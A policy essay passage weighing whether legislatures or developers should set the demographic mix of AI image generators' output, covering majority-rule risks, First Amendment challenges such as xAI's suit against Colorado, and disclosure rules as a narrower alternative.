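People who never use a generator can't influence its developer by cancelling a subscription, but many of them can vote. This is the main argument for letting a legislature set the demographic mix of generated output. It could hear from nurses, employers and minority groups, choose a reference population in public and give regulators the power to collect figures that companies now keep private. It could also apply one rule to every developer, so that none loses customers by being the first to correct a skew. Representational harm builds up across many companies' products, so each company has little reason to pay for reducing its small part of the total.

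But voting gives the least protection to groups that a majority dislikes. A government that punishes same-sex relationships could forbid generators to show same-sex couples, and one that wanted women to stay at home could forbid images of female executives. An election may also reverse official targets. According to Brookings, the Biden administration emphasised protection against unlawful discrimination in AI, and Trump opposed its focus on equity. If the law had set the demographic mix, a change of president could have altered who appeared in every company's generated images.

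American companies and campaigners have also raised free-speech objections to opposite kinds of rules. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI's complaint calls developing an AI model an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes the company's claim that Colorado would force it to "embed the state's preferred views" in its systems. The digital rights group EFF (2026) similarly objects on free-speech grounds that the FTC would judge which outputs are accurate enough.

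Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, supports this second challenge with two Supreme Court decisions. In 2011 the court gave video games full First Amendment protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media case, it rejected the idea that a state may interfere with private speech to create what the state considers a better ideological balance. A law requiring half of all generated CEOs to be women, or 89% of them to be men, would closely resemble such interference.

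It is less certain how far the protection extends to AI. A developer that deliberately chooses whom to depict has a stronger claim to be expressing something than one whose default arose by accident. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a platform's decisions remain expressive when its owners leave them to an AI tool. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, points out that people use AI models for many purposes, only some of which are protected speech. Rejecting a job applicant because of her sex is not protected merely because software recommended it, whereas a picture in a novel or a political advert is much closer to ordinary speech.

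The objection is also weaker when the government is the customer. An agency can specify what it wants in its own brochures without controlling what the vendor sells to everyone else. But a large buyer can still influence the public product if the vendor finds it cheaper to maintain one version.

Requiring developers to publish their targets and measured defaults would restrict their speech less than dictating the demographic mix of their outputs. It would also give people who disagree about the right target the evidence they need to argue. A disclosure rule can still raise free-speech problems, particularly if officials decide what a company must admit. EFF argues that the disclaimers in the FTC's draft make its constitutional problem worse, because a company would need them only when its outputs departed from the commission's idea of accuracy. Requiring the same counts for every model, whatever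 the results, would avoid that particular problem.
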